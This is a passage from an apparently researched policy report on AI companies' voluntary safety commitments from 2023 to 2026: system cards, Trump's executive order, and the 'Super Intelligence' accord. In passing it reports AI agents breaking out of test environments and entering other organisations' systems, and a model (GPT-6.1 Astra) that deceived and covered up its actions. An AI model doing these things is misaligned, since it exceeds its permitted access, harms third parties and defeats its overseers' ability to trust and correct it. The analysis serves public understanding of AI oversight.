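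Mistral, a French company that never signed the 2023 commitments, had the largest fall, at 37 points. American politics is unlikely to explain that fall, and its actual causes, which may include the new questions, may also have lowered the American companies' scores.

Wan and colleagues found that companies had stopped publishing some information they used to publish. For example, fewer of them now describe the stages of a model's training, but the White House text never asked for that. On the subjects the text asked about, the index can't show a trend because it has no set of questions that stayed the same.

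Companies also became less willing to take part. Among the signatories, Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to file a report in 2025, and Stability AI did not reply. One company that declined said it wasn't an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit firms that sell to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. None of these reasons is political, though a company with a political reason would probably not have given it.

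### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Individual releases provide clearer evidence than the averages because, under the sixth promise, companies should publish a report for each significant new model in scope.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card, though it promoted the model as its most capable yet. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* accused the company of breaking its White House promise to publish reports, and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta had been publishing system cards. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) made the same accusation and said the promise almost certainly covered the model.

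Google first defended itself by calling the release "experimental". It planned to publish the card once the model became generally available, according to a TechCrunch story of 3 April summarised in Best of AI's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). It published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the release, while the model was still a preview. Google promised in the card to publish a detailed technical report after general availability.

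Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long. The next day, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, had called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google told them that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

Calling the model "experimental" is a weak defense for Google, because the promise covers "public releases" and members of the public could use the model. Google's better argument is that the White House text sets no deadline for the report, so a three-week delay is hard to call a clear breach on the wording alone. But the delay defeated much of the report's purpose, because people used the model for three weeks without the promised information about its limits and dangers.

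The dispute then moved to the safety commitments that companies had made at the Seoul summit in 2024. *Open Letter Background Information*, by the campaign group PauseAI, records that Google updated its model card on 28 April to mention outside testers but did not name them. In August British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. The company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute was among the testers, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

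### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's card appeared, and published no system card for it. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said the model would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". Researchers complained that OpenAI was lowering its standards. Critics seem to have said little about a broken promise to the White House, though that accusation was prominent in the Gemini case.

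Whether OpenAI broke the promise depends on what the July 2023 text means by the "current" frontier. If it means the frontier in 2023, which is the likelier reading, OpenAI probably owed the public a report. If it means the frontier at the time of release, OpenAI's answer is good, because the company launched two stronger reasoning models in the same week and published the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* for them.

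A report would have been useful in either case. SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming of AI systems, tested GPT-4.1 later that month and found it three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, CyberScoop reported. SplxAI had a commercial interest in finding problems, but OpenAI had published no safety report to check the result against.

Neither case looks much like an attempt to please the new administration. A company with that aim might have dropped its findings on bias and kept those on biological weapons and cyberattacks, which the government still wanted tested. Instead, Google delayed its findings on all subjects, and OpenAI omitted them entirely. Competition explains this better, and TechCrunch linked Google's missing cards to its faster releases. Google might have published sooner if the White House had still been reminding companies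 of their promises, but there is no way to test that.

### OpenAI's Pro versions

The clearest dispute of 2026 concerns GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March together with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The system card covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; "SOTA" means "state of the art"), Parv Mahajan and a co-author argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several risky kinds of work, including biological research, and that OpenAI had published tests of its abilities but none of its safety.

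Readers soon corrected part of the argument, and the post was amended. Pro seems to run the Thinking model several times in parallel and select the best answer, so it is probably not a separate model. OpenAI had taken the same approach since o3-pro in 2025, when it referred users to o3's system card because the underlying model was the same. For the Pro version of GPT-5, it called its tests of the ordinary version "strong proxies", though it repeated the biological tests because that model was close to a danger threshold.

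The disagreement is about what a safety report should describe. If dangerous abilities come from the weights, one card can cover both versions. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had objected about o3-pro that "the model isn't the only thing that matters", which is why developers call the document a system card. Mahajan and his co-author had found some evidence for Brundage's view when they accidentally ran a biology test on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro, at a cost of $6,000, and it did considerably better than they expected.

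They did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise to the White House, and that would be hard to prove. The promise requires a report for each significant new "model" release, and OpenAI can reply that Pro contains no new model. The omission probably did not break the promise, though it left the public less informed.

### What the newer reports contain

Signatories have continued to publish reports on most of their important models. OpenAI issued its *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists about a dozen cards with dates between November 2025 and August 2026. Those are the dates of the latest updates, so they do not prove that each card came out with its model.

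The companies' model documentation may have become less detailed. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes a report that found Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. According to the report, Anthropic had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. The report describes similar steps backwards in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and presents the pattern as common to the leading developers.

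Reports on agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are rarer still. Researchers found disclosed safety evaluations for only four of the 13 agents they identified as having the highest levels of autonomy, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Companies build many agents on existing models, so a developer can meet the literal terms of the 2023 promise by publishing a card for the model, without disclosing anything about how the agent behaves.

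### Companies that never signed

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that the company said it had tested the model internally but gave no details. By then Google had published a system card late and OpenAI had skipped one for a model it considered less important, while xAI had published nothing on its best model.

A year later, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which signed the 2023 commitments. This is consistent with the promises still having some effect, but also with careful companies having been more willing to sign. Apple signed, but Wang and colleagues gave it a score of 13%, which suggests that signing is not enough by itself.

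The same index describes an industry-wide shift between 2024 and 2026, in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually gave up their bans on military uses of their models. The shift began while Biden was president, and none of the eight promises forbids military work.

### Where each promise stands

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is uneven, and most of it concerns a few large developers. "Continued" in this table means that at least some signatories still do what they promised.

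| 2023 commitment | Conduct since January 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Continued |
| 2. Sharing information on dangers | Continued, and grew with the government; little evidence between companies |
| 3. Protecting model weights | Continued, judging by what companies disclose |
| 4. Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | Continued |
| 5. Marking AI-made content | Too little evidence |
| 6. Public reports on new models | Continued for most major models, with some decline in promptness and content |
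| 7. Research on societal risks | Too little evidence |
| 8. AI for large problems | No comparable evidence |

On red-teaming, Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI named the outside parties that tested their models for risks, while Google and Meta did not. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a November 2025 table, includes tests of biological and chemical knowledge and of cyberattack skills. There is less evidence that companies still test for discrimination and other societal harms. Even at the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every danger on the White House's list.

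The commitment to share information with the government can be compared before and after the change of administration, and it has fared better under Trump than under Biden. Wang and colleagues gave the point for this commitment only to OpenAI and Anthropic, because those two had testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Google and Microsoft signed their own agreements in May 2026, so four signatories would now earn the point by the same standard.

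More companies now describe how they protect model weights. At the end of 2024, five of the 16 signatories had earned points for this. In the 2025 index, 8 of the 13 companies disclosed their measures, including Anthropic and Google. The two counts cover different groups of companies, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to their own requests for information. Companies may also be disclosing more without having improved their security.

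Several signatories still run bounty programmes. In 2025 OpenAI published extensive details of one that covers its AI, and IBM also earned the index's point for having a programme. Anthropic did not earn the point because it had not disclosed key terms of its programme.

The index is of limited help on marking content. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM and OpenAI earned the point for disclosing how to detect material from their flagship models, but those models produce text, which the White House commitment does not cover. The later evidence on images and audio is mainly companies' own statements, such as the letters Google and Amazon wrote in January 2025.

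Evidence about research on societal risks relies even more on the companies' own descriptions, chiefly Anthropic's account of its work on discrimination. The index does not score this research or work on climate change or cancer. The eighth promise also covers helping the public understand AI. A decline in that effort would be almost impossible to detect, because none of the sixteen companies had earned the point for it in 2024.

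## The Trump administration's own voluntary agreements

On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The order opens with a complaint about the "bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on the same developers. By the end of September Trump had also signed a set of safety promises with six companies, five of which had made promises to Biden.

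Trump had objected that Biden's policy burdened companies with rules, so he could ask them for voluntary help without contradicting himself. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) suggests that he was reacting in June to the cybersecurity risks of the newest models.

### The order of 2 June and the draft it replaced

Trump almost signed a stricter order in May. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had already invited top AI executives when it abruptly postponed the signing. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump rejected the draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, his AI czar until early that year, raised concerns.

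The order changed little during the delay. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to the leaked draft that Politico published on 22 May. BGR found two notable differences. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and Trump cut this to 30, although some industry officials had wanted 14. He also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks may have won on timing but had lost the larger dispute. Cooksey added that people in the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

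Much of the order, which the government published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about protecting computers from AI-assisted attacks. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal systems and to set up a clearing house where government and industry could coordinate the search for software flaws. Section 3 concerns the developers. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework with them. Under it:

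1. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides, in consultation with other officials. The test is how good the model is at cyber tasks. The agencies measure this through a classified benchmarking process, and may share their assessments with developers and researchers where they think it appropriate.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
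4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early and use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those trusted partners, so the public may wait considerably longer than a month for access after the government first sees it.

Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. In 2023, the companies had promised to test for both dangers.

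Trump's framework would give officials the model itself if the developer agreed, whereas Biden's order required companies to report their test results but not to hand over the model. Trump also ruled out reading section 3 as authority for any mandatory licence or clearance before release. The section contains no procedure for cases in which officials find something dangerous but the developer still wants to release the model.

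### Models the government held back

The government was sometimes less deferential that summer. According to Transformer, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Export controls are binding law, so Anthropic had to comply.

The June order cannot have been the legal basis for these restrictions. Its framework was not due until 1 August, and section 3 gives officials no power to stop a release. The export controls came from separate powers that the order did not change.

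The delay to GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. OpenAI may have waited because officials asked it to, which would fit a voluntary system, or because it knew the government could restrict its model, as it had restricted Anthropic's, or both. It is strange that a company would need an "approval" when the president had just disclaimed any clearance requirement. The government clearly influenced when these models reached users, but the order's text is a poor guide to how it did so.

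### The framework of 4 August

The White House met the companies on Tuesday 4 August, three days after the order's deadline. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies attended, and describes the meeting as an attempt to end the confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Microsoft also attended.

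The meeting produced a framework for evaluating models, but Forlini (2026) reported that evening, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House had no plans to publish it. Outsiders know the framework's broad purpose and the names of some companies at the meeting, but not its terms or exactly what each company accepted. The June order is the best public guide, but it only describes what the framework was supposed to contain.

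It makes sense to keep the NSA's cyber tests secret. If the NSA published them, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn what the government worries about most. But Trump's order uses the word "classified" only for the benchmarking process. The White House could have published the rest, such as how a developer applies, how long officials keep the model and what happens to their findings, without revealing the tests.

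Smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy, according to Nolan. A developer that was not at the meeting has good reason for concern, because if it builds a model that crosses the threshold, it would have to negotiate under terms that its larger competitors had seen months earlier.

The 2023 commitments look open by comparison. Biden's White House published them the day the first companies signed, so Wang and colleagues could later score all sixteen signatories against the text. Nobody outside the government and the companies could do the same for the August framework.

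### How the accord came about

A series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments prompted the third agreement. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

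Trump did not accept that there was a serious problem. The week before the signing, he was still calling the revelations a "HOAX" that his political opponents were exploiting, according to Sanger. He also rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

Both sides nevertheless had reasons to want an agreement. Several states had passed laws that require AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents, and Crowell & Moring note that Illinois also requires safety audits. Data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that many on Wall Street expected to exceed $2 trillion, and investors would want to hear that its models were under control. A voluntary agreement let both the companies and Trump show that they were acting, without Trump having to introduce a new regulation.

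Trump hosted the companies' leaders for lunch at the White House on 29 September and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day on his social network, Truth Social. "Super Intelligence" is the term he now prefers for AI. The accord consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. The text itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

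Besides Trump, the signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

### The four layers

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord word for word. Each company agreed to set up four "layers of controls and audits":

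1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team. Its job is to check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
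3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who carries out a separate assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It oversees the other three layers, receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The clause about hacking is the most demanding part of the accord because it commits companies to a result. The rest of the first layer commits them to monitoring, which they can do carefully and still miss something. If a model breaks into someone else's network, its developer has broken the hacking commitment even if it didn't intend the break-in. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed an incident of roughly this kind before they signed.

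The audit could turn out to be weak. The auditor assesses whether the controls are operating "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company's policy is to scan one in a hundred of its agents' sessions for signs of hacking, an auditor could confirm that it does so and give it a clean report without asking whether that is enough. The word "evaluator" allows a tougher check, since evaluators of AI usually test the model itself, but the accord lets each company choose.

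Business Standard notes that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe one method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass audits while meeting quite different standards. The regular meetings might make those standards more similar, but they carry a legal risk because competitors who agree on how to develop a product can face antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development.

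Sending reports to a board committee makes it harder for directors to claim later that nobody told them about a problem. Any further effect depends on whether the committee's members are willing to overrule the company's executives, and the clause does not define "independent".

### Did the companies agree to embedded experts?

Sanger reported in the New York Times that the companies had agreed to place outside experts among their model developers and to let those experts raise the alarm about anything that looked wrong. He called this the only way in which Trump's accord goes beyond Biden's, and compared the experts to the international inspectors who visit nuclear sites.

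The promise would be important because an expert working inside a company could watch a model during training and learn of a problem the day it appeared, while an outside auditor might visit once a year and see mostly what the company had prepared.

The accord's wording does not support Sanger's claim. In the passages that The Western Journal quotes, the third layer refers to "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and none of the four layers mentions embedding anyone or protecting whistleblowers. Mascellino, Business Standard, Yeni Şafak and Crowell & Moring all describe the third layer in the same terms. In the same passage as his claim, Sanger mentions a recent essay by Amodei that proposed embedded experts as part of a plan to slow down development, and he may have been thinking of that.

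A company could choose to meet the third layer by embedding an evaluator. It could equally hire a firm to review its paperwork.

### The accord beside the 2023 commitments

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Sixteen companies, in three rounds over a year | Six companies, on one day |
| Subjects | Eight promises, on matters from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and climate change | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that enter systems in unintended ways |
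| Outside checks | Independent experts take part in red-teaming; outsiders can earn rewards for finding flaws | An external auditor or evaluator assesses each company's controls |
| Public reporting | A report with each significant new model in scope | None |
| Duration | Until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force | No end date; the companies commit themselves whether or not a law requires the same |
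| Enforcement | No penalty, and nobody with the job of checking | No penalty; each company's own board committee oversees it |

Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had signed the 2023 commitments. xAI is the only newcomer. Its signature is a gain because the company had previously made no public promise about safety to any White House and had released Grok 4 without a system card.

Eleven of the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments did not sign the accord at its launch: Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Microsoft, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Some of them do not build the most advanced models, so their absence is unsurprising. Microsoft's absence is harder to explain, since it attended the August meeting and has a testing agreement with CAISI. The accord states that "every company" is responsible for developing its technology safely, but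 only six companies committed to act on that responsibility.

Only the first of the eight promises from 2023, on red-teaming, has a close counterpart in the accord. Even there, the accord does not name radiological weapons, models that copy themselves, or societal harms such as discrimination. The other subjects that are missing are:

- warning governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities;
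- protecting model weights from theft;
- rewarding outsiders who find flaws;
- marking AI-made content;
- publishing a report with each new model;
- research on bias, discrimination and privacy;
- using AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

Companies might discuss dangers at their regular meetings, but the stated purpose of those meetings is to set standards. Bias and climate change were never likely to appear in an agreement with this administration. The omission of model weights is odder, because Trump's June order had made it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and the weights are the most valuable thing an adversary could steal from an AI company.

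Of the promises missing from the accord, the one to publish reports will matter most to outsiders. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card in 2025, anyone could see that the card was missing, and journalists made an issue of it within days. If a company neglects its internal controls in 2027, the people in a position to notice will be its staff, auditor and board, and the accord does not require any of them to tell the public.

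The accord is stronger than the 2023 text in some other ways. It covers training as well as deployment, and the summer's incidents showed that a model can do harm during training. It refers to each company's own models, without the comparison to other companies' models that made the scope of the 2023 text hard to determine. OpenAI's reason for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1, that it was not a frontier model, might therefore be less persuasive under the accord. The companies also promised to keep the controls "regardless" of whether a law requires them, so a signatory cannot easily argue that a new state or European law has ended its promise.

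In principle, the FTC could treat a breach of the accord as deception, as it could with the 2023 commitments. Trump claimed only that the accord was "morally binding".

### The arguments of Sacks and Buchanan

Sacks, who had reportedly objected to the May draft, was among the accord's most enthusiastic supporters. He wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility for the safe development of their products" and adopting new controls and outside audits, which he considered far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never happen. His two positions are consistent, since he opposed having the government examine models for three months before release but supported companies examining their own models and hiring outside auditors.

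He is probably right about international agreements. When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington the week before, the only concrete result on AI was a plan for experts from the two countries to start talking. Sanger recalls that Biden's officials needed about 18 months to persuade Beijing to endorse one sentence saying that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

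But Sacks's case is easier to make because he compares the accord with a treaty, its slowest alternative. A law wouldn't need China's consent, and the FRONTIER Act was already pending in Congress.

Zuckerberg made a more modest case, calling it a significant positive step that every major American lab had committed to internal controls and several layers of review. The best evidence for trusting companies this far came from OpenAI. Days before the signing, it had stopped work on a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model showed high levels of deception and covered up its own actions. OpenAI found the problem itself and acted on it at some cost. However, it did so without an accord, and its caution on one occasion does not show what five other companies would do.

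Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, argued that the government would have to do more. He told the Times that AI had advanced so fast since 2023 that it was "even clearer now the federal government will need to act once again". As a former Biden adviser, he has an interest in defending the order that Trump revoked. But he was also criticising the limits of his own work, and he has consulted for Anthropic, one of the companies he thinks the government should regulate.

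The incidents of 2026 support Sanger's view. The companies had spent several years building systems to warn them of trouble, and by their own accounts those systems failed. Sanger notes that the companies discovered nearly all the cases only afterwards. He also points out that drug companies cannot approve their own medicines and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft, while an AI company needs more permits for a new data centre than for the model it will train there.

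Another weakness is that the accord may change little. According to Sanger, many of the executives at the lunch were already taking the steps they promised, and Crowell & Moring notes that many developers already have internal safety teams. Critics made the same complaint in 2023. The external audit and the board committee are the parts most likely to require something new, so they are the best tests of whether the accord has any effect.

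Each company agreed to police itself and hire its own auditor. No signatory has a right to inspect another, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other".

On balance, Buchanan has the better argument, though the accord is still worth having. Sacks shows that it was quicker than a treaty, but that doesn't settle what happens when a company's controls fail and nobody outside finds out.

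### From October to December

Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune.

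Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other uses of AI that can be peaceful or harmful; and "model control and accountability". The third area is closest to the incidents that led to the accord.

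The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the new group will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's task force. The memorandum creating the department's task force focuses on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. It also mentions guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate companies' compliance measures, which could one day give a company a practical reason to take its audits seriously.

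The accord itself had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of Clayton's force met the six companies to set some. According to a Reuters report, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026;
- announce by the same day a process for introducing internal controls;
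- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027;
- "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance.

The companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

The meeting took place during another scare, this time over reports that an AI breakthrough might threaten widely used encryption. The force and the companies used the occasion to say that recent discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat.

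These dates clearly improve on the original accord and the 2023 commitments, which had none. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor. The announcement due in December will be the first public disclosure the accord has required of the companies, although a description of a process is much less informative than an auditor's findings.

The timetable is tight, and its order is a little strange, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards that those auditors will presumably check. It is also unclear what the controls will cover. The White House referred to "critical areas", but nobody had yet fully defined them, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting.

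In December the White House met with the same six companies that had signed in September, so the accord does not seem to have gained any members. Neither CNA nor The News International names any auditor the companies have chosen. According to Crowell & Moring, California passed laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, so the state may help decide who is qualified to do the audits the companies promised Trump.

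The signatories accepted in the accord that turning the four layers into law may make sense "over time". The closest bill in Congress is still the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. The legislative text that Trump ordered on the day of the signing was a definition of "Super Intelligence".
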